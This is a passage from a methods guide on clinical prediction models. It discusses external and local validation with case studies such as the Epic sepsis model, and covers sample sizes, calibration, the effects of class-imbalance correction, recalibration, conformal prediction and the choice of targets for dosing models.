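Combining the designs helps find the cause of a drop in the score. A drop on new patients from the same hospital and years points to overfitting, leakage or chance. If the score drops only in later years, something has changed over time, and if it drops only at other hospitals, the cause is probably patient mix, measurement or treatment habits. To test whether patient mix is the cause, an analyst can reweight one group of patients to resemble the other and recalculate the score. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) recommends such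 reweighting when a hospital has to rely on a test done elsewhere. Reweighting works only if the two groups overlap, and 100 patients may include very few who resemble those of the new hospital.

### How often researchers test models elsewhere

External tests are still uncommon in many fields. *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia* (2026) compares the best models from 17 studies of low blood pressure after the start of anaesthesia. Only one model was tested at another institution, with an AUC of 0.654. Three were tested on later patients at the same institution, with AUCs of 0.697, 0.893 and 1.000. An AUC of 1.000 in such a task is more likely to come from an error or a tiny sample than from a perfect model.

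*Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025), a review of models for intensive care, found that a third of the studies included external validation. Where studies reported the AUC for both the original and outside patients, it was often nearly 0.05 to 0.1 lower in the outside patients. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity* (2026) reviews models that predict heart damage from a class of cancer drugs. Only seven had been externally validated, mostly on small samples.

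*Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (2025) found a higher pooled AUC in external tests (0.87) than in internal ones (0.83). But only 6 of the 30 studies included both kinds of test, so the two averages come largely from different models and cannot show how a given model's score changes in external testing.

### A pneumonia model in two Nanjing hospitals

*Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a neural network that predicts liver injury in children with *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* pneumonia, a bacterial lung infection. The network uses the child's age and five blood measurements. The study, published in *Scientific Reports*, included 1,321 children at two hospitals in Nanjing, 55 of whom had liver injury. The researchers tried ten kinds of model, and the neural network did best. Its AUC was 0.914 on the training patients, 0.829 on an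 internal test set and 0.755 on 640 children at the second hospital.

Yesil attributes the lower external AUC to overfitting to regional practice or local laboratory values. Regional practice is an unlikely cause because both hospitals are in the same city, and chance could account for the whole difference between 0.829 and 0.755. If liver injury was equally common at both hospitals, about 27 of the 640 children at the second hospital had it. A standard approximation then gives a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.86 for the external AUC. The internal test set had even fewer cases, so 0.829 is less certain. It is also too high if the researchers used that set to pick the best of the ten models. The network probably does rank children better than chance at the second hospital, but 27 cases are too few to tell how much worse it performs there.

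### When the ranking survives and the cut-off fails

A model can keep a respectable AUC on new data even when its original cut-off no longer works. PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires* (2026) summarizes a study by Nazim-E-Alam of a network that detects pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. The training images came from Guangzhou, where the cut-off gave a sensitivity of 95%. On images from Bangladesh and Vietnam, the network still tended to give higher scores to children with pneumonia, but almost no scores reached the cut-off, so a hospital using the network unchanged would have missed nearly every case.

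*Development of Venous Thromboembolism Risk Prediction Models* (2026) shows a milder version of the problem. It reports results on an outside dataset for 20 models that predict blood clots from gene activity. The AUC fell for all 20 but stayed above 0.75 for nine, which the paper presents as a sign of strong generalizability. But sensitivity across the 20 models was only 37% to 62%, so even the most sensitive one missed more than a third of the patients with clots.

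### Antipsychotic drugs: new hospitals or too many inputs?

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known case in psychiatry of accuracy failing to hold in new trials. The researchers used data from five antipsychotic drug trials with a total of 1,513 patients to predict who would improve within four weeks. According to PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), accuracy was 66% to 77% within the trial that supplied the training data and no better than 50% in the other trials. When the researchers trained on four trials and tested on the fifth, accuracy was about 54%.

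Chekroud (2018) reported an early version with 125 inputs in *Why Validation Matters*. The table shows the range of balanced accuracy across the five trials. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| How the models were tested | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On their own training patients | 74.6% to 100% |
| Ten-fold cross-validation within one trial | 50% to 73.7% |
| On a random half of the same trial | 48% to 60.6% |
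| On the other four trials, averaged | 50.5% to 54.2% |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 48.9% to 58.7% |

Chekroud and colleagues suspected that the trials differed too much for a model trained on some to work on others. For example, one trial enrolled older adults, while another enrolled young people in a first episode of psychosis. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor accuracy to the number of inputs instead. They mixed patients from 18 trials and drew random training and test groups of the same sizes as in the 2024 study, so that differences between trials could not explain a poor result. With 33 plausible inputs, random forests had a balanced accuracy of 61%. Adding 104 inputs of random noise reduced it to 53%. For elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks weak effects, adding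 184 noise inputs reduced it from 58% to 54%.

Hieronymus and colleagues also ran a leave-one-trial-out test with the 33 inputs. For 16 of the 18 trials, the result was within the range expected from random groups of patients. On three further trials not used in training, a combination of five models reached 68%.

The 2018 figures support their explanation. Models tested on a random half of their own trial did little better than chance, so most of the loss occurred without any change of hospital or protocol. Those models had an average of about 150 training patients for 125 inputs. The cross-validated scores were higher partly because each model trained on more patients. If they were also the best scores from many settings, selection inflated them too. The 2025 study shows that the failure can be explained without differences between trials, but its intervals are too wide to rule out such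 differences.

Accuracy held up better in a later study. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 62% to 69% in cross-validation and 64% to 66% in the other group. Accuracy was similar in the two tests, but modest in both.

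### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, well below the developer's figure. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis.

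Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of this model, so a single test could have made it look either useless or good.

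Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a second version that each health system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They chose the cut-off in each system that would detect 60% of sepsis cases, so that they could compare the systems fairly.

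| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity (scale 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old model's AUC in the same four systems was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new model was better in all four, but a hospital could not safely use another's cut-off. At Michigan, Emory's cut-off of 37 would have detected fewer than 60% of cases, and probably far fewer.

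Local tuning may explain some of the improvement, but the study cannot isolate its effect, because all four systems tuned the model and Epic had also changed the algorithm. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) adds that the new version was trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. The study is a temporal validation of four locally tuned models, not a test of one unchanged model at four sites. Its results may also somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because doctors saw the alerts, which could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, since recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels.

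### Whether a model is ever "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is truly validated. Patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, so one external test shows only how the model performed in one setting at one time. Even good results in dozens of hospitals would not guarantee the same in another hospital or in later years. They also question journals that require every development study to include an external validation, because researchers may then report only the setting where the model did well.

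Sperrin and colleagues conclude that a model can only be "valid for" a named population and setting. Their example is T-MACS, a model for detecting heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. If a Manchester hospital developed it for its own use, a test in London would add little. Careful internal validation could be enough, provided the sample was large and represented the intended patients. A London hospital that wanted to use T-MACS would need to test it on London patients.

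Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. Many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, and Youssef and colleagues think such models should not be expected to perform equally well everywhere. For example, they would want to know how a model for predicting readmissions could work as well in Mumbai as in Palo Alto.

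These positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before use and monitoring afterwards. They differ mainly over the value of evidence from other hospitals. For a hospital deciding whether to adopt a dosing model, a local test is the most relevant evidence. But results from other hospitals can help it decide which models to test, and a small hospital may have too few patients to run a local test.

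### How many patients an external test needs

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, quote a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies in detail. At the running example's prevalence of 20%, that means 500 or 1,000 patients. If accuracy fell from 90% in cross-validation to 80% in only 100 patients from a second hospital, the difference would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the drop would be barely distinguishable from chance.

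Riley and colleagues prefer calculations that fit the particular model. For a model that predicts a number, such as a daily dose, one requirement is a precise estimate of R²:

$$n=\frac{4R^2(1-R^2)^2}{\mathrm{SE}^2},$$

where SE is the largest acceptable standard error. Their example is a model that predicts pain scores. A test on 53 people gave an R² of 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.60. To narrow the interval to a total width of 0.1, the standard error must be 0.1/3.92, or about 0.0255, and the formula gives 886 people. Separate calculations for the other performance measures gave smaller numbers, and the largest requirement decides the sample size.

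For the teicoplanin model, with its cross-validated R² of 0.66, the same formula gives about 470 independent patients. The original study had 257 children.

These numbers make purely local testing difficult. A hospital that starts 100 patients a year on the drug would need five years to collect 500, and by then its patients and laboratory methods may have changed. Youssef and colleagues believe that even small amounts of local data can help adapt a model. That may be true of a simple adjustment, but a small sample cannot show that the adjusted model is safe. Hospitals with few patients would have to pool their data or rely partly on tests in similar hospitals.

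### What to do after a poor result

If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. Recalibration adjusts the probabilities without retraining the network, often by estimating just one or two numbers, so it needs far fewer patients than building a new model. Recalibration or a new local cut-off might have made the chest X-ray network usable in Bangladesh and Vietnam, but neither can help a model that ranks patients poorly.

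If the inputs relate to the outcome differently at the new hospital, the analyst has to refit the model by re-estimating its weights on local patients. Starting from the old weights can reduce the data needed, but a complete refit is a new development study, and 100 local patients would again be too few, even for logistic regression. Combining data from both hospitals is often better, and Van Calster and colleagues suggest considering the type of hospital as an extra input.

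A hospital can also restrict the model to situations where it works. Epic advises against using the new sepsis model's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are too variable. But in the four health systems, this restriction excluded between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, and those patients had no reliable score before they became ill.

When the AUC is close to 0.5, as in the mammography network's external test, recalibration cannot help because the model ranks cases about as well as chance. Restricting the model to a group helps only if the researchers named that group in advance and the model does clearly better in it. Searching many groups for a good score would repeat the selection error from cross-validation. The hospital should abandon the model unless a fault in the data explains the result and the analyst can correct it.

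An updated model also needs its own test, on patients whose data were not used in the update. The four health systems did this by tuning on past patients and testing on later ones. Sperrin and colleagues warn that local updating creates a set of slightly different models, and that someone has to document and maintain each one.

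## Calibration of the predicted probabilities

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts the risk of toxicity on the standard dose. Doctors plan to reduce the dose for anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, a threshold that should reflect how harmful each kind of error is. They test the model on the records of patients who all took the standard dose. The model predicts a 30% risk for 50 of these patients, but only 5 of the 50 had toxicity. Doctors who followed the model would reduce the dose for all 50, although the group's observed risk was 10%, which is below the threshold.

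The model is badly calibrated for these patients. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and neither accuracy nor discrimination measures it. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model predicts "no toxicity" for all 50 patients and is right about 45 of them, so its accuracy is 90%. Halving every predicted probability would not change the AUC, which measures ranking, but it would lower these patients' predicted risk from 30% to 15%, and they would all keep the standard dose.

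Five cases give only a rough estimate of the risk. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 50 is 4% to 21%, so the true risk is very unlikely to be 30% but could be just above the threshold.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give a real example with far more data. Researchers tested two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on two million people in the United Kingdom and found almost equal AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At a treatment threshold of 20%, the first, well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the second would select 206 because it overestimated risk.

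Good calibration is not enough either. If 20% of patients need a reduced dose, a model that gives everyone a probability of 20% is well calibrated but cannot distinguish the patients who need the reduction from those who don't. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compares 21 classifiers, and a rule of this kind came first on one of the calibration measures.

### From the average risk to the calibration curve

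Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. The first, mean calibration, requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall event rate. A model can meet this requirement while overestimating the risk for half the patients and underestimating it for the rest.

Weak calibration also requires the spread of the probabilities to be right. To check it, the analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions:

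$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 for patients who had the outcome. The calibration slope $b$ should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, for instance, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a real risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a real risk of 25%.

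The calibration intercept $a$ should be 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk. Analysts usually estimate it with $b$ fixed at 1. For the 50 patients in the toxicity example, it is −1.35, the log odds of 10% minus the log odds of 30%. Some studies instead report the $a$ from the fit in which $b$ is free, which is a different number. *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism* (Ko, French and colleagues, 2026) does this.

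Moderate calibration means that the observed frequency matches the prediction at every level of risk. The analyst checks this with a calibration curve, a smooth line that plots observed frequency against predicted risk. The curve should follow the diagonal, but it can bend away from the diagonal even when the calibration slope and intercept are both ideal. Strong calibration would require correct probabilities for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider utopian.

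The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. For the 50 patients, the score is 0.13 with the predicted risk of 30%, and it would be 0.09 with a prediction of 10%. Giving everyone the average risk $\pi$ produces a score of $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.16 when 20% of patients have the outcome. A model with a higher score than that gives worse probabilities than the average risk alone.

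### Measuring calibration with 100 patients

The analyst cannot measure calibration on the training patients, because a network that has memorized its training data is confident and right about all of them. In the running example, the analyst can pool the 100 held-out predictions from cross-validation and fit the slope model to them. A separate fit in each fold would include only four patients who needed the reduced dose. Like the cross-validated accuracy, the pooled slope describes the hospital's training procedure rather than the sixth network in particular.

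If the analyst repeats cross-validation and averages each patient's held-out probabilities before fitting the calibration slope, the slope describes an average of many networks. Averaging tends to make probabilities less extreme. Ko and colleagues used four kinds of model to predict blood clots in hospital patients. The individual models had slopes between 0.88 and 0.98, but their averaged predictions had a slope of 1.04. A hospital that will use a single network should therefore calculate the slope separately for each repeat.

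With 100 patients, of whom 20 needed the reduced dose, the calibration slope is very uncertain. By a rough calculation, the measured slope for a perfectly calibrated model with an AUC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. With 1,000 patients, the standard error would be about 0.08.

A calibration curve requires still more data because it has to be accurate at every level of risk. The rule of thumb is therefore 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it. For small datasets, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope.

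Many machine-learning papers report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead. The analyst sorts patients into bins by predicted probability and averages the absolute gaps between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. Because the gaps are absolute, chance differences don't cancel out, and ECE overstates miscalibration in small samples. Suppose ten patients all have a true risk of 20% and the model predicts exactly that. The expected number of events is two, but exactly two occur only 30% of the time, and the average gap is about 10 percentage points. With 100 patients in ten such bins, a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an ECE of about 10 points.

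Two bins of 50 patients would reduce this false error to between 4 and 5 points, but overestimates and underestimates within the same bin would cancel out. The ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins, which is why Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, regard comparisons based on it as unreliable.

### Why small networks give extreme probabilities

Overfitting is one cause of poor calibration. An overfitted network's predictions rely on chance patterns in its training data that don't hold for new patients, so its predicted probabilities are too high for new patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk.

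Long training makes this worse. Once a network classifies all its training patients correctly, more training can always lower the cross-entropy loss by enlarging the output weights, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. The table shows a simplified network that correctly classifies every training patient and 90% of new ones. The sums passed to its output sigmoid function are all 2 or −2 at first, and 4 or −4 after more training.

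| | Sums of ±2 | Sums of ±4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted class | 88% | 98% |
| Loss on training patients | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Loss on new patients | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy on new patients | 90% | 90% |

The extra training leaves the accuracy unchanged, but the network now assigns a probability of 98% to predictions that are right 90% of the time. Early stopping helps if the analyst monitors the loss on patients outside the training data, but monitoring accuracy would not detect the problem.

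In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that deep networks were overconfident and that larger ones were worse. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) cites this result and reports that training a network on other data first improved its calibration. By contrast, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image networks at the time were among the best calibrated, and that a network's design mattered more than its size. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) concludes that advances in design have affected calibration in complex ways without steadily improving it.

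These results provide little evidence about a small MLP trained on tabular patient data. Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison is more relevant because it used tabular data and included an MLP. Without recalibration, the MLP was among the three worst classifiers on cross-entropy loss and tended to do worse than predicting the average risk for everyone. More data does not always solve the problem. Ko and colleagues trained on 132,330 hospital stays, 1,187 of them with a blood clot. On later patients, their neural network had a calibration slope of 0.88, compared with 0.98 for logistic regression, although the AUCs were similar (0.890 and 0.894).

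Simpler models are also overconfident when data are scarce. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known. One setting had 200 patients and, like the running example, eight inputs and about 20 events. A form of logistic regression designed for small samples had typical slopes of 0.72 to 0.75. TabPFN-3.5, a large network trained in advance on simulated tables, was slightly underconfident, with slopes of 1.02 to 1.19 at 200 and 500 patients.

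Models developed on 3,000 patients often failed to meet Ebrahim's criteria for weak calibration, which were an average predicted risk within 1 percentage point of the truth and a calibration intercept and slope within 0.1 of their ideal values. At event rates of 10% and 30%, between 63% and 83% of samples produced a model that met these criteria with logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 or a second pretrained network. Ebrahim did not test an ordinary MLP, but one with 201 weights can overfit more easily than a logistic regression with nine coefficients.

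### What oversampling does to the probabilities

Oversampling the rarer class makes its predicted probabilities too high, even if the network learns perfectly. If the analyst balances the running example by including each reduced-dose patient four times, a network that learns these proportions will give an average patient a 50% probability of needing the reduced dose, when the real figure is 20%. In general, $r$ copies of each positive patient multiply the odds by $r$, so an output $q$ corresponds to a real probability of

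$$p = \frac{q}{q + r(1-q)}.$$

If each positive case appears four times in the training data, an output of 60% from an otherwise well-calibrated network corresponds to a real probability of 27%. The leukoplakia network was trained on repeated cancer cases. If it was otherwise well calibrated, an output of 50% corresponded to a cancer risk of about 19% in the study sample and 4% in the series the sample came from.

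Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, found that these corrections made logistic regression strongly overestimate risk, with no gain in AUC. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024; published in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2025), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the work to six algorithms, not including neural networks. They simulated 18 settings, 2,000 times each. One setting had eight inputs, a 20% event rate and 247 training patients. The four algorithms with no built-in correction for rare classes were well calibrated when trained on the original data. After the researchers balanced the classes, every model overestimated risk except a random forest with oversampling, and that model also overestimated risk on real intensive-care data.

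*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of balancing classes on ten clinical datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted diabetes in a survey of 253,680 Americans, 13.9% of whom had it.

| Training data | AUC | Brier score | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.098 | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Cases of diabetes duplicated | 0.82 | 0.173 | −1.71 | 0.90 |
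| Other respondents removed | 0.82 | 0.183 | −1.83 | 0.98 |
| Artificial cases added (SMOTE) | 0.80 | 0.160 | −1.47 | 0.62 |

Balancing the classes multiplies the odds of the outcome, which should lower the calibration intercept by 1.82 here. Duplication lowered it by 1.62. The AUC hardly changed, but all three balanced versions had a worse Brier score than the 0.120 obtained by predicting a 13.9% risk for everyone.

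The damage may be smaller for models built from decision trees. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that SMOTE raised their ECE by only 0.009, and that recalibration removed the damage. In Andersen and colleagues' data, SMOTE also did much less harm than duplication to one tree-based model, but it did almost as much harm as duplication to the neural network. The result for trees may therefore not apply to an MLP.

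Weighting the rarer class more heavily in the loss has the same effect as duplicating its patients. In *An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification*, a small study of slipped discs, 74% of patients were in the positive class, so balanced weights lowered the predicted probabilities for that class. The weighting alone should produce a calibration intercept of about 1.05, close to the reported 0.999. The Brier score was 0.218, worse than the 0.192 from giving every patient a probability of 74%.

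Analysts usually oversample to detect more patients of the rarer class. Lowering the cut-off achieves much the same without distorting the probabilities. If each patient of the rarer class appears four times in the training data, flagging patients above 50% is equivalent to training on the original data and flagging those above 20%. If a network has already been trained on duplicated patients, the formula above can correct its probabilities. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a correction for models trained on balanced data and reports that it generally improved them. According to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, such a correction does not work for SMOTE, because the artificial patients also change what the rarer class looks like.

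### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling

Two common methods of recalibration work on the network's output sum $s$, before the sigmoid function:

$$\text{temperature scaling: } \mathrm{sigmoid}(s/T), \qquad \text{Platt scaling: } \mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha s + \beta).$$

Temperature scaling estimates one number, the temperature $T$. With $T = 2$, a probability of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. A probability of 50% always stays at 50%, so accuracy at that cut-off does not change. For the same reason, the method cannot undo oversampling when this requires turning 50% into 20%. Platt scaling can do this with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1.39$. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of customers leaving a telephone company, temperature scaling also failed to correct tree-based models trained with class weights.

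Isotonic regression assumes only that the real risk never falls as the output rises. It orders patients by output and merges neighbours into groups until the observed frequency rises from each group to the next. This flexibility is risky in small samples. If none of the 30 patients with the lowest outputs needed a reduced dose, the method gives them, and future patients with outputs in the same range, a probability of zero. Yet 0 out of 30 is compatible with a real risk of about 10%.

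The analyst must fit any of these methods to patients the network did not train on. Training predictions look nearly perfect, so a method fitted to them would correct very little. When there are too few patients for a separate group, the analyst can instead use the pooled held-out predictions from cross-validation, as in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025). In the running example, the hospital would fit Platt scaling to the 100 held-out predictions and apply it to the sixth network. This assumes the sixth network is about as overconfident as the other five.

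The 100 predictions used to fit the recalibration cannot also be used to test it. Platt scaling makes the calibration intercept exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1 in the data used to fit it, however poor the probabilities are for new patients. Testing the recalibration requires other patients, or an outer loop of cross-validation that repeats the recalibration in each round.

Recalibrating on too few patients can worsen calibration. Ebrahim measured error as the average gap between predicted and true risk. For TabPFN-3.5, developed on 500 patients with a 10% event rate, Platt-type recalibration on 100 further patients raised the error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Recalibrating on 500 patients reduced the error when the original model was poor, but increased it when the model had been developed on 3,000 patients from the same population. Isotonic regression was the worst method at both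 sample sizes, but it did best in the telephone study, which had several thousand customers and badly distorted probabilities.

Larger comparisons also give mixed results. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth corrections worked better than methods that sort predictions into bins. But in Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, Platt scaling lowered the cross-entropy loss only 49.8% of the time. It was more likely to help weak models than strong ones.

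Recalibration that uses only the network's output cannot separate patients who have the same output. Suppose the network predicts a 60% probability of needing a reduced dose for 50 older patients, of whom 80% need one, and for 50 younger patients, of whom 40% do. Overall, 60% need a reduced dose, so the calibration curve is perfect at that point, but the predicted probability is too low for the older patients and too high for the younger ones. Correcting this requires a better network, or separate recalibration by age with enough patients in each group.

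### Reporting an interval or abstaining

Van Calster and colleagues say that it can be reasonable not to develop a model when the dataset is small. If the hospital goes ahead, it can report a range with each probability and make no recommendation when the range includes the treatment threshold. In the toxicity example, the interval for the observed risk was 4% to 21%, so a strict version of this rule would leave the decision for all 50 patients to their doctors.

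Conformal prediction is a more formal way to abstain. It gives each patient a set of classes instead of a single class, and chooses the set so that it contains the correct class with a stated probability, such as 90%.

1. Train the network on 80 patients and keep 20 for calibration.
2. Score each of the 20 as one minus the probability the network gave to the recorded class, so that a high score means a bad prediction.
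3. Find the 19th smallest score, because 90% of 20 + 1, rounded up, is 19. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new patient, include every class whose score would be 0.70 or less.

If a patient has a 10% probability of needing the reduced dose, the prediction set contains only the standard dose. At 60%, the scores are 0.40 for the reduced dose and 0.60 for the standard dose, so the set contains both and the model in effect abstains.

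Conformal prediction works with any network, however badly calibrated, provided new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration groups the hospital might have drawn, and a single predictor can fall short of it. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) calculate that with 100 calibration cases, about 46% of predictors include the correct answer less than 90% of the time, and about 10% do so less than 86% of the time. By the same formula, a hospital with 20 calibration patients has a 7% chance of getting a predictor that includes the correct answer less than 80% of the time.

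Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a stricter guarantee, in which the user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level for reaching it. This makes the prediction sets larger, so the model abstains more often. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, the hospital would need at least 29 calibration patients.

Neither guarantee applies to each class separately. The sets could contain the correct dose for 98% of standard-dose patients but only 58% of those who need a reduced dose, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The hospital could calibrate each class using only the patients in that class, but the group of 20 would include only about four who needed the reduced dose. With fewer than nine such patients, the method can guarantee 90% for them only by including the reduced dose in every patient's set.

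## Why matching past doses does not show that a dose is right

The network in the running example learned from records in which 20 of 100 patients received a reduced dose. Suppose doctors reduced the dose for 14 of them after side effects on the standard dose, and for the other 6 from the start because they looked frail. Nobody knows how those 6 would have done on the standard dose. If the network predicts "standard dose" for one of them, cross-validation counts an error, although the prediction may be right and the doctor too cautious. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities would not show which dose was right, because they would only match the doses doctors chose.

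### Three things a dosing model can learn to predict

Researchers train dosing models on different targets, and a small error means something different for each.

| Training target | What a small error means | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The dose clinicians gave | The model prescribes much as they did | Whether their doses were right |
| An "optimal" dose from a formula or another model | The model reproduces the calculation | Whether the calculation suits real patients |
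| The drug level or outcome after a dose | The model forecasts well at the doses patients received | What would happen at another dose |

The teicoplanin model learned the doses that clinicians gave. *Prediction of Antipsychotic Drug Doses for BPSD in Alzheimer's Disease* (Hong, Tao and colleagues, 2026) took the same approach with brain scans from 86 people with Alzheimer's disease and symptoms such as psychosis. The network predicted each patient's antipsychotic dose in a standard unit that makes different drugs comparable. Doses ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 units. In five-fold cross-validation, the average error was 0.19 and the correlation with the real doses was 0.66. Both figures probably overstate the network's accuracy, because the researchers used the held-out patients to decide which stage of training to keep.

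Hong and colleagues acknowledge that no "gold standard" exists for these doses. Doctors followed the patients until their symptoms remitted, so the recorded doses were probably high enough, but lower ones might have worked too. The possibility of a lower dose matters because US regulators warn that people with dementia who take these drugs have a 60–70% higher risk of strokes and death.

### A computed "optimal" dose: ceftaroline in 20 children

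A computed target is meant to avoid copying clinicians, but whether the target is right then depends on the computation. Ceftaroline is an antibiotic that works against some resistant bacteria, and there is little evidence on the right dose for small children. Frasca, Gazzaniga and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and precision medicine*, used the records of 20 children from a Milan study of patients aged 2 to 24 months.

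1. They treated repeated courses of treatment as separate events, which gave 58 events.
2. For each event they calculated an "optimized" dose, the one predicted to bring the concentration in the blood closest to 10 mg/L.
3. They split the events at random, with 46 for training and 12 for testing.
4. They trained eight models, including an MLP, to predict the optimized dose from 13 inputs such as weight, height and kidney function.
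5. They simulated the concentrations that each model's doses would produce and counted how many fell within the therapeutic range of 1 to 10 mg/L.

The table shows five of the eight models. XGBoost and LightGBM, like the random forest, are built from decision trees.

| Model | Average error | R² | Simulated to reach the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1.53 mg | 0.94 | about 50% |
| XGBoost | 2.04 mg | 0.89 | 91.5% |
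| LightGBM | 2.92 mg | 0.84 | 92.4% |
| Random forest | 4.21 mg | 0.93 | 94.2% |
| Linear regression | 4.34 mg | 0.74 | about 50% |

The MLP had the smallest error, but only half of its doses led to a simulated concentration in the range. The random forest's average error was nearly three times as large, yet 94% of its doses led to a concentration in the range. Frasca and colleagues suggest that the MLP's complex patterns led to precise predictions that were sometimes out of range.

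The choice of target is a simpler explanation, because 10 mg/L is the upper limit of the range. Suppose a child needs 60 mg to reach exactly 10 mg/L, and concentration is proportional to dose. A prediction of 59 mg gives 9.8 mg/L and counts as a success, while 61 mg gives 10.2 mg/L and counts as a failure. A model with tiny errors in both directions would fail about half the time. A model that recommended 30 mg would be off by 30 mg but still succeed, because the concentration would be 5 mg/L. However, the choice of target does not explain the random forest's 94%, because the random forest recommended more than the MLP for 11 of the 20 patients whose doses Frasca and colleagues list.

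A larger problem is that XGBoost's doses in the same list are too close to the doses doctors gave to explain the reported improvement. For 19 of the 20 patients, the two doses were the same to within rounding. Yet Frasca and colleagues report that 85% of the concentrations simulated from XGBoost's doses were in the range, compared with 37.5% of the measured concentrations. Most of that difference must come from the simulation or from differences in when nurses drew the blood. And if XGBoost was as accurate as reported, the "optimized" doses were also close to the given ones, so the computed target was little more than a copy of past prescribing.

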